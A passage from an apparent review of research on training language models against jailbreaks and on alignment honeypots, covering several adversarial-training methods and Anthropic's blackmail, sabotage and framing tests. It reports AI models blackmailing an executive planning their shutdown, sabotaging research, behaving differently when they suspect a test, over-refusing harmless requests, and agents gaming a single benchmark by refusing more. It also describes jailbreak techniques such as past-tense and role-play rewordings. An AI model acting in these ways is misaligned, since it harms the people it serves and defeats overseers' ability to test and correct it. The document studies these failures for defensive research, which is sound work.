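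Zhang and colleagues recommend putting safety data into the main post-training mixture instead of adding it afterwards. In the two-feature model, this would also help because a longer training run gives a small share of exceptions more time to take effect. A developer who discovers the problem after the model is finished can't do this.

### Why harmful requests in ordinary wording are scarce

A search for failures discards plain harmful requests that the model already refuses. Real traffic, such as the ChatGPT sample used by Yuan and colleagues, contains some plain harmful requests, but collecting many is hard. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, a developer would have to sort through about 50 million messages to match the 50,050 plain harmful prompts in WildJailbreak. A classifier could do the sorting, but it would miss some harmful requests, and those may be the same ones the chat model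 answers. Developers commonly have a language model write the requests instead, as was done for WildJailbreak, but this gives the requests a recognisable style of their own.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* adds a reason that has less to do with collection. People can word a request in so many ways that a small fixed dataset covers only a few of them, and learning to resist attacks takes more examples than ordinary learning does. The paper starts from two known failures. A safety-trained model may refuse an elaborate attack yet answer the same request when someone translates it into a language with little training data, or puts it in the past tense, as in asking how people used to forge doctors' notes. Both rewordings are natural sentences that the training set happened to leave out, and people can write them without searching for the model's weaknesses.

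### Sampling likely prompts from harmful answers

The paper's remedy is Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT). Adversarial training can fall short because the procedure misses the worst small change to a given prompt, or because its starting prompts cover too little of the language people use. Earlier methods mainly address the first problem, while DAT is also meant to widen the coverage.

One method finds ordinary-looking prompts by working backwards from harmful answers. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is good at answering a prompt but not at producing a prompt that fits a given answer. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text at any position. Given a harmful answer and a blank prompt, it can fill in prompts that would plausibly lead to that answer. This step is called inpainting.

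The researchers took harmful answers for 100 behaviours from HarmBench and had LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, write 1,000 prompts for each. They ran every prompt on the model they wanted to protect, scored the resulting answers for harm, and kept the best 16 prompts per behaviour, 1,600 in all. They then trained on

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x+\delta)\big)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ret}}}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

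In the maximum term, *y* is the harmful answer and *y*_ref is a refusal. The change δ applies to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. An inner loop searches for the δ that makes the harmful answer most likely relative to the refusal, and the outer loop trains the model to make the refusal more likely than the harmful answer despite δ. The KL term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations that made up half the training data. The KL term is the same quantity that self-written answers produce in A3.

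The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. An attack counts as successful if any of its attempts works. The direct attack sends the plain request 1,000 times. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request over 20 steps. The fourth column also includes two attacks not listed separately, an optimised string of characters and random scrambling of the text. MixAT is an earlier method that combines changes to the embeddings with attacks in text.

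| Training | Direct | PAIR | Inpainting | Any of five attacks | Complies with XSTest's safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Changes to embeddings only | 0% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 1% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 4% | 13% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 2% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT's advantage is almost entirely in the inpainting column. The test prompts there cover different behaviours from the training prompts, but the same kind of diffusion procedure generated both, so they share any style it produces. The evaluation included no past-tense or translated requests, so it doesn't show whether DAT fixes the failures that motivated it.

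The paper does offer evidence that the prompts don't just reflect one model's quirks. Inpainting prompts found on Llama-3-8B were more varied than optimised strings or scrambled text and transferred much better to five other models. Increasing the number of training prompts per behaviour from one to 16 cut inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%, while compliance on XSTest stayed at around 40%. When the researchers trained on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour instead of the most effective, inpainting still succeeded 61% of the time at equal compliance.

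However, that filter tends to drop plain requests that the model already refuses, because it keeps only prompts that get harmful answers from the model under training. An ordinary search for jailbreaks has the same drawback. DAT therefore finds natural text that the model handles badly, rather than a representative sample of how people ask for harmful things.

The direct column is the closest test of ordinary wording, and every kind of adversarial training improved the results in it. As in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the model usually refused such requests before this training, and the 33% is the share of behaviours for which at least one of 1,000 answers was harmful. These results show no sign of the model becoming more willing to answer a request because it is plainly worded.

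DAT's compliance with XSTest's safe questions fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, a loss of 49 questions out of 250, and most of the other adversarially trained models did about as badly. The UltraChat conversations didn't prevent this over-refusal, although they made up half of the data. They were ordinary, harmless exchanges, and nothing in the training set resembled a harmful request without being one. Another defence, circuit breakers, kept compliance at 67.2%, but its training data included XSTest itself.

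The paper also proves that if the loss never exceeds *B* in absolute value, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by an average of ε in total variation distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions with no overlap), then the risks on real and diffusion prompts differ by at most 2*B*ε. This supports looking for a generator that writes like real users. But the bound takes ε as given, and at ε = 1 it adds nothing to the assumption that the loss lies between −*B* and *B*. Estimating ε would take a large sample of real harmful prompts, which developers lack.

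### Letting AI agents search for the mixture

With so many choices to make, developers have begun to hand the search to AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to fix in small open models. The agents proposed training methods and data, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and saw its benchmark scores. They couldn't use benchmark data or train the model on a stronger model's answers.

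For jailbreaks, the model was Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues report that, averaged over three sets of disguised harmful requests, the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The method also improved the score on a fourth benchmark that the agents never saw.

The published breakdown of training data covers all 1,601 methods proposed across the ten problems, so it shows what the agents tried but not which mixture worked best on jailbreaks. Nearly all the methods used prompts built from templates (94%), and most also used public datasets (88%) and the target model's own answers (74%). In 55% of them, the agents built matched pairs of examples that differ in only one respect. In 63%, they included protection against forgetting, either a KL penalty or a portion of ordinary instruction data. This protection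 was incomplete on jailbreaks, where the chosen method still lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by around ten points, though that loss was within the study's margin of error.

For jailbreaks, the median training set had only about 900 examples, and among the methods the agents tried, those with larger sets didn't tend to get better scores. The methods differed in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of size, but it agrees with the WildJailbreak runs, where the kinds of examples mattered more than the number.

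The agents' best method for deception, which used matched pairs, aimed to stop Gemma-2-2B from going along with false statements in a prompt. Training it only to correct such statements could have taught it to contradict any statement, so the agents put true and false statements into identical wording and trained the model to affirm the true ones. The wording then didn't indicate which response was right. The method closed 82% of the gap, but the study didn't test it without the pairs.

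Chen and colleagues ran three teams of eight agents on jailbreaks, scoring each team on a single benchmark. Every team improved its own score, and the median agent on two of the teams closed 69% and 79% of the gap. On the benchmarks a team hadn't seen, its winning method changed the score by an average of no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents had found fixes for the style of requests in their own benchmark. The style shortcut can therefore return when developers choose the proportions by testing against a single style of attack, even if the training data is varied.

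Scoring on a single benchmark also rewarded refusing more. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst cases, the model answered only 6% of harmless prompts, below the required 58%.

How much the right data can achieve seems to depend on the model. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 could change only the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap in simulated conversations covering all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Free choice of data helped much less with sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. Agents limited to SFT closed at most 4.5% of the gap with any data they could build, and 6.0% with public data alone. When they could also add a KL term that trained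 the model towards its own better answers, they closed 18.7%. Each condition was run only once, so the difference between 4.5% and 6.0% may be noise, but the jump to 18.7% suggests that the training objective limited this model's improvement more than the data did.

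## Training objectives that make the answer depend on the request and not its wording

Several jailbreak defences also change the training loss, as the KL term did in the sycophancy experiment. They train the model to ignore a disguise, to state what is being requested before answering, or to keep refusing while an adversary disturbs its internal states. With any of these defences, the model can still rely on the style shortcut if every disguised prompt in training is harmful.

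### Copying the answer to the plain prompt

Consistency training pairs a plain prompt *x* with a disguised version *x̃* of the same request, and trains the model to respond to *x̃* as it already responds to *x*. If π₀ is the model before training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence between the old model's answers to the plain prompt and the new model's answers to the disguised one. Unlike the KL term for A3's general data, it starts high when the disguise changes the answer. Chua and colleagues devised this method to reduce biases such as sycophancy and called it bias-augmented consistency training (BCT).

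*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* applies BCT to harmful requests from HarmBench. The researchers disguised the requests with role play, added text before or after them, or hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain version and answered the disguised one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model, all of them built from harmful requests.

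They compared BCT with three alternatives. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the refusal more likely relative to the model's own harmful answer. Ordinary SFT used refusals written by an older model. Activation consistency training (ACT) compares internal states instead of answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h_{0,t,l}(x)\right\|^2\right]$$

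Here *h* is the model's internal state at layer *l* and token *t*, and the average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Training | Jailbreaks built on ClearHarm: success | Disguised harmful prompts from WildGuardMix: success | XSTest's safe questions: answered | Disguised harmless prompts: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
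| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| SFT on an older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

BCT nearly eliminated the jailbreaks, but Gemini then refused about a quarter of disguised harmless prompts. The drop in helpfulness on XSTest was about half as large and within the margin of error. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern after training on disguised harmful prompts alone. The effect was much weaker in four Gemma models, whose answer rate on disguised harmless prompts fell by 3 to 8 points after BCT. Part of Gemini's drop comes from how the researchers chose the final version, since some milder settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less. The researchers expect a suitable data mixture to fix the over-refusal, but did not test one.

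BCT may also have reduced Gemini's general ability. After BCT on jailbreaks, Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU, while the model without BCT scored 90.3% in the paper's sycophancy experiments. If both measurements used the same procedure, the training lowered the score by about five points.

ACT caused little over-refusal on disguised prompts, although its training pairs were also all harmful. This may be because its targets differ from one request to the next, whereas refusals are much alike. A model that only recognises the disguise can still refuse, but it can't reproduce the internal state for a particular request. However, ACT stopped far fewer jailbreaks on Gemini.

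### Why harmful pairs are not enough

Consistency training aims to make a model respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. But when every pair of requests is harmful, the target is always a refusal, so a model that refuses anything disguised fits the data as well as one that ignores the disguise.

In the two-feature model, suppose that a disguise hides half the harm, so that *h* is 1 for a plain harmful prompt, 0.5 for a disguised one and 0 for anything harmless. Before training, let *b* = −4, *w_h* = 8 and *w_s* = 0, with *a* = 2. Plain harmful prompts then score +4 and disguised ones score 0. Consistency training on harmful pairs raises the disguised score to match the plain one. Each step changes *b*, *w_h* and *w_s* in proportion to their inputs, which are 1, 0.5 and 2, so the weight on style grows the most.

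| Prompt | Refusal rate before | After harmful pairs | After harmful and harmless pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 98% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Disguised harmful | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Disguised harmless | 2% | 45% | 2% |
| Plain harmless | 2% | 4% | 2% |

With harmless pairs included, the weight on style stays at zero and the weight on harm doubles, so the model learns to react to fainter signs of harm, as the developer intended. The starting values are invented, so the 45% is only illustrative, but the direction of the effect would be the same with other values.

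Sycophancy training gives a more encouraging result. Its targets are answers to multiple-choice questions, so no single response fits them all. A model could still learn a shortcut, avoiding whatever the user suggests, because the user always suggests a wrong option. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* measures how much more often a model picks an option when the user has suggested it. A model that avoided the user's suggestions would score below zero. After consistency training, all three models still scored one to seven percentage points above zero, depending on the model and method. However, the test included no questions where the user suggested the right answer.

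### Training on the model's own answers

BCT generates its target answers once, before training. On-policy consistency training (OPCT) instead has the model write a new answer to the disguised prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of that answer as a reply to the plain prompt, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_0(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

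This is the KL divergence in the other direction. If a model explains how to sell counterfeit goods because the prompt presents the request as part of a novel, the frozen copy assigns those words a very low probability as a reply to the plain request, and training makes the model less likely to produce them. Training therefore corrects mistakes that the model currently makes.

For jailbreaks, the 100 training pairs again included no harmless requests. On new requests with the same type of disguise, BCT and OPCT both kept attack success between 0% and 4%. A harder test used an attacker model trained by RL against each defended model. The attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

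| Model and training | Adaptive attack success | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, OPCT | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, OPCT | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
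| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, OPCT | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

GPQA contains difficult science questions, and MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems. The paper's summary and discussion give other averages for BCT under this attack, but OPCT is ahead of BCT on all of them.

The perfect defence of gpt-oss-20b after BCT means little, because the model could hardly perform other tasks. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500 after OPCT, which is more than "minimal" degradation. The comparison between the two methods does not isolate the benefit of fresh answers, because BCT ran at ten times OPCT's learning rate, which could account for some of the damage BCT did.

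Models trained with OPCT resist new attacks well, but this may be because they recognize harm better or because they treat role play in general as a sign of an attack. The paper reports that BCT caused more over-refusal than OPCT on gpt-oss-20b, but it doesn't give refusal rates for harmless prompts after jailbreak training, so the results don't show whether OPCT avoids the style shortcut.

### Stating the intent before answering

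Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, train a model to write down what the user is asking for before it responds. Their method, Intent-FT, splits each target into a statement of intent *i* and an answer *y*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(i\mid \tilde{x}) + \log \pi_\theta(y\mid \tilde{x}, i)\right]$$

The training data includes 100 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, each paired with the plain request behind it. DeepSeek-V3 received both versions, explained how the disguised one revealed the harmful aim, and then wrote a safe reply. The model being trained receives only the disguised version. About 500 ordinary reasoning prompts also have statements of intent, so that the model learns to write one every time. In use, a marker at the end of each prompt makes the model begin its response by stating the intent.

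This objective makes it harder for the model to rely on recognizing attacks instead of harm, much as specific reasons did in *Refuse without Refusal*. The model has to find the request within the framing before it can write that the user wants to sell counterfeit goods.

The table gives attack success on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The adaptive attack and PAIR both refine their prompts over several attempts, and DeepInception uses nested fiction.

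| Model and training | PAIR | DeepInception | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 88% | 49% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Intent-FT | 19% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, none | 99% | 63% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Intent-FT | 22% | 6% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, none | 98% | 86% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Intent-FT | 40% | 0% | 0% |

An attack counted as successful only if a judge gave the answer the maximum harm score, so these figures leave out partly harmful answers. By this measure, all three models already resisted the plain versions completely. Intent-FT had little effect on general ability in Qwen and GPT-4.1 mini, but Llama lost 4.8 points on a set of science questions.

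On XSTest's safe questions, Intent-FT lowered refusals in Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, while further safety training on plain harmful prompts raised them substantially. The paper reports no such reduction for Qwen. When asked how to "smash" an exam, the Intent-FT model inferred that the user wanted to do well, and answered. But XSTest's safe questions are plain questions with alarming words, and neither the evaluation nor the training data included harmless requests inside role plays. A model could learn to infer a harmful intent whenever a prompt looks like an attack, so its statement of intent would still depend on the prompt's style.

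Yeo and colleagues also gave the generated statements of intent to models that had not learned to write them. With a statement added to the prompt, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini resisted many attacks that had succeeded without it, but Qwen benefited much less. The statements evidently contain useful information about the request. It is less clear how much training on them helps, because the comparison model trained on plain harmful prompts without statements. A fairer control would use the same 100 disguised prompts with ordinary refusals, since training on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts reduced successful attacks even without statements of intent.

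### Disturbing the model's internal states

Another approach leaves the harmful prompt in plain wording and applies the attack inside the model. Versions of this idea, called latent adversarial training (LAT), appeared in 2024 in work by Casper and colleagues and by Sheshadri and colleagues. The inner and outer loops work as in Distributional Adversarial Training, but the change δ applies to an internal state *h*:

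$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x, h+\delta), \qquad \min_\theta\; -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x, h+\delta^*)$$

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) instead changes the prompt's embeddings, before they reach the first layer. Neither method puts role play or stock phrases in the training prompts, so the model can't learn to associate them with refusal. The search also takes less compute than rewriting text, because gradients show which way to change the numbers.

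If only harmful prompts are disturbed during training, the model could still learn to recognise the disturbance, much as Kurakin and colleagues' image classifier learned the pattern of a one-step attack. Refusing whenever its internal state looks unusual would fit the training data. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same disturbances to harmless prompts and uses a KL term to keep the model's original answers to them. These prompts are in effect disguised harmless examples, with the disguise applied to the model's internal state instead of the text.

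According to the same paper, LAT can miss real jailbreaks partly because earlier versions usually search for a disturbance that produces one fixed harmful answer, or remove a single internal direction associated with refusal. Both methods tend to make the model comply directly, whereas real attacks may also elicit harm through fiction, code or another language. The paper proposes searching for several disturbances at once and favouring sets whose effects are large and different from one another.

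A small change to the embeddings of a plain request usually doesn't correspond to any real text, and a three-paragraph role play may lie far outside the region that the search covers. On Llama-3-8B, CAT reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests from 25% to 0%, but PAIR's success rate was 70% after training, compared with 67.5% before.

### MixAT: paraphrases and disturbances together

*MIXAT* (2025) addresses this by starting some of its attacks from a reworded request. By default, in half the training batches, it rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches for a small change to the embeddings of the rewritten prompt. In the other half, it searches for a small change to the embeddings of the original request.

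The table covers two models, Llama-3-8B and the lightly safety-trained Zephyr-7B. "Plain" is the success rate of direct harmful requests, "any" is the share of requests for which at least one tested attack worked, and "XSTest" is the share of the 250 safe questions the model answered. R2D2 trains on optimised strings of characters, and RPO and PAT add a fixed defensive prefix to every prompt. LAT appears in two versions, one with a KL term to preserve general behaviour and one with ordinary SFT data. DualAT trains on paraphrases and disturbances separately.

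| Training | Zephyr: plain | Zephyr: any | Zephyr: XSTest | Llama: plain | Llama: any | Llama: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% | 25.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| R2D2 | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% | – | – | – |
| CAT | 0% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| LAT, KL | 10.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% | 2.5% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| LAT, SFT | 5.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% | – | – | – |
| RPO | – | – | – | 17.5% | 100% | 97.6% |
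| PAT | – | – | – | 7.5% | 82.5% | 79.2% |
| Paraphrases only | 17.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% | 22.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% | 0% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with optimised strings | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

The CAT, LAT and PAT results come from the researchers' own training runs. A publicly released Llama model trained with LAT did better, at 40.0% for any attack and 63.6% on XSTest, but the researchers could not reproduce it. The attack tests used only 40 requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points.

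Training on paraphrases alone produced the harmful side of the style shortcut. On Llama, it cut the success rate of paraphrased attacks from 45% to 2.5%, but plain requests still succeeded 22.5% of the time, only one request fewer than before. The model now refused disguised requests more often than plain ones, the same warning sign seen in the image classifiers. Zephyr complied with 17.5% of plain requests after training on paraphrases alone, and with 7.5% after training on paraphrases with disturbances around them but no plain requests. Adding plain requests to the training data lowered compliance with them to between 0% and 2.5% in most runs.

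MixAT resisted the tested attacks best, but it made models answer far fewer of XSTest's safe questions. Llama answered 40.0% of them, down from 98.0%, and two larger Qwen models fell from about 99% to between 40% and 47%. A likely reason is that a disturbance around "How do I kill a person?" reaches prompts close to "How do I kill a Python process?", and training makes the model refuse throughout that region. Paraphrase-only training, which never disturbs the plain request, preserved far more of these answers. On 40 simple harmless questions phrased like HarmBench's harmful ones, Llama refused 35% after CAT training and 15% after MixAT.

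The XSTest figures vary widely with the random seed, though. Three Zephyr runs that differed only in their seed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the safe questions, with the same overall attack success. Differences this large make it impossible to rank methods with similar scores or to tell whether the share of paraphrases affects over-refusal, but they are still too small to explain a fall from 98% to 40%.

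MixAT's robustness also depends on which attacks are used to test it. In the Distributional Adversarial Training study, prompts generated by a diffusion model still usually succeeded against MixAT. Its training started from persuasive paraphrases, which extended protection towards one family of real prompts but did not cover natural language as a whole.

### What the data mixture still has to provide

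Consistency training copies whatever the model does with the plain prompt. If the model writes a fake doctor's note when asked directly, consistency training will teach it to write one inside a role play as well. For a new category of harm, the model therefore needs training on plain harmful requests paired with correct refusals before consistency training can help. The BCT experiments avoided this problem by discarding requests that the model did not already refuse, so the training could not fix the model's responses to those requests.

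Disguised harmless prompts need more careful targets. A novelist who asks for a scene about requesting a day off wants a scene, so a target copied from the answer to the plain request would leave out the fiction. A better target is the model's own answer to the disguised prompt, if that answer is helpful. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.1% of such prompts before BCT, so it could have supplied nearly all the targets. For Intent-FT, the same prompts would need statements that describe the harmless request inside the framing.

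For CAT and MixAT, the harmless examples need to resemble the harmful ones in both wording and framing, unlike the everyday conversations in Distributional Adversarial Training. Perturbing such closely matched harmless prompts would penalise a model for refusing every input in the region around an alarming word.

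## What developers reported from training frontier models

A model can also learn to recognise the style of its developer's own alignment tests. Many of these tests are honeypots for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file system. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model reads a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. The test measures how often the model blackmails him. If the developer then trains the model on thousands of similar scenarios, the model could fit the data by learning either "never harm people to reach a goal" or "behave well when the situation looks like a honeypot".

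Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They think that in situations the training didn't cover, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AI characters, much of it from science fiction. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That fits the explanation, although the model often misbehaved under its own name too.

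### Training on scenarios like the test

The researchers first tried training on scenarios with the same structure as the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. After a judge model removed the transcripts in which the AI chose the unethical option, they fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in RL worked even less well, probably because that model evaluated such situations poorly.

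Better answers made a much larger difference. While generating the transcripts, the researchers added a passage to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The most effective passage told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. With the passage added, the answers more often gave ethical reasons for leaving the bait alone. The researchers deleted the passage before training, so the trained model saw only the answers.

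| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, with any answer that avoids the bait | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with answers that give ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

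The AI avoids the bait in all the honeypot transcripts, so the drop from 15% to 3% comes from how it explains itself. Like the specific refusals in *Refuse without Refusal*, an explanation has to refer to the situation, whereas a model can "do nothing wrong here" by responding only to the situation's style.

Honeypot training lowered the score on one family of tests to 1%, but Kutasov and colleagues found no such improvement on automated audits that the training didn't target. In these audits, another model uses invented users, documents and tool results to try hundreds of different ways of provoking bad behaviour. The training therefore didn't make the model much safer in general. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to lower test scores this way, since it makes misalignment harder to detect.

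Only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on these honeypots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 runs of the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. Sonnet 4.5 improved by more than 50% over Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's main audit measure, but this doesn't contradict the experiment, because the company had also rebuilt much of the rest of its safety training.

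### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The best dataset in these experiments consists of conversations in which the model gives a user advice but takes no action itself. The user faces a difficult situation where breaking a rule or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the result of 85 million tokens of honeypots, a 28-fold reduction in data. The model trained on them also had the best overall score on an older version of the automated audit, ahead of the models trained on either honeypot set.

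To make the data, the researchers generated dilemmas for each section of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants the model to have. Claude drafted and revised a user's message, then wrote an answer using extra instructions. Finally, it reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match. Skipping this final rewrite raised misbehaviour on the honeypots to 19%, while skipping the revision of the user's message raised it to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

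That 19% complicates the comparison. Without the rewrite, the advice data left the model almost as bad as before training, and worse than the honeypots with ordinary answers did. Using training data unlike the test didn't lower the test score by itself. The advice data's advantage on the wider audit might come from being unlike the honeypots or from having better answers, since the honeypot answers never went through the same rewrite. Training on honeypots with rewritten answers would separate the two explanations.

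Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on material that resembled the tests even less. They generated documents about the constitution, along with stories in which AI characters act well, and trained a base model on them before a general round of chat training. With a large and well-constructed set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later RL. The researchers aren't sure which qualities of the stories matter. Some portray good psychological habits, such as setting boundaries, but any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work equally well.

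### Distance from the test and distance from real use

The examples least like the test did best, which fits the case for on-distribution data if "on-distribution" means similar to real use rather than to the test. Users often ask a chat model for advice on awkward decisions, but they hardly ever give it evidence of an affair shortly before shutting it down. The advice conversations were therefore closer to real use than the honeypots were in most respects, though less like the test.

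These advice conversations also resemble the plain harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, because they raise an ethical problem without the staging that marks a honeypot. A model that is careful only when it detects a staged test would give bad advice in them, and training would correct it. However, giving advice is different from doing agent tasks that contain temptations, and a model that gives good advice might act badly when it has the tools to do so. The transfer from advice to action in these experiments is therefore real generalisation, which the researchers attribute to teaching the model reasons.

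Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the failing cases sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. They object to using it for blackmail in a honeypot because the blackmail is a symptom of a wider failure, and the training can remove the symptom without fixing the failure.

In another experiment, the researchers changed only the context around the user's message. Most of the RL environments for harmlessness consisted of a harmful request or jailbreak attempt with a short system prompt or none. The researchers added tool definitions, which the model never needed, and more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances in which helping might seem acceptable. Misbehaviour on the honeypots fell faster during training with these versions included, an improvement the researchers describe as small but significant.

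A likely reason is that the original environments required caution only in simple chats, so "refuse harmful requests in a chat without tools" fitted the data as well as "refuse harmful requests" did. Adding unused tools means the presence of tools no longer predicts whether the model should refuse, much as WildJailbreak used the same tactics on harmful and harmless prompts. But the tools and the varied system prompts arrived together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

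### Suspicion of being tested

A model that relies on a honeypot's appearance may also write that it is in one. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is probably being tested. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test far more often than earlier Claude models did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found unprompted remarks about being tested in 16.6% of its scenarios with Sonnet 4.5, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, counted unambiguous references to being tested in 58% of its tests of Sonnet 4.5, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. In Anthropic's automated audits, Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that the scenario seemed to be a test, or refused for that reason, in about 13% of transcripts.

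Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors when the institute asked it directly whether a scenario was a test or real use. Training seems to have changed the weight the model gives to signs of a test more than its ability to detect them. In the two-feature model, the weight *w_s* would rise while the signal strength *a* stays the same.

Anthropic found a matching change inside the model. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable subject. On honeypots very similar to those in training, the feature that grew most between an early version of Sonnet 4.5 and the final one was for fake or suspicious content. They measured this before the model had written anything, so its own remarks about tests couldn't have caused the growth.

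Suspicion can also lead a model to refuse ordinary work. In one audit, Sonnet 4.5 received an automated request to review a system and look for improvements. It declined to make changes, partly because the request described the model as an autonomous agent with permission to edit configuration files. The scenario was artificial, designed to lead to collusion between AI agents, but Anthropic points out that both details are fairly common in real use of Claude. A model that treats them as warning signs will sometimes refuse honest customers, as a chat model does when it refuses a harmless role play.

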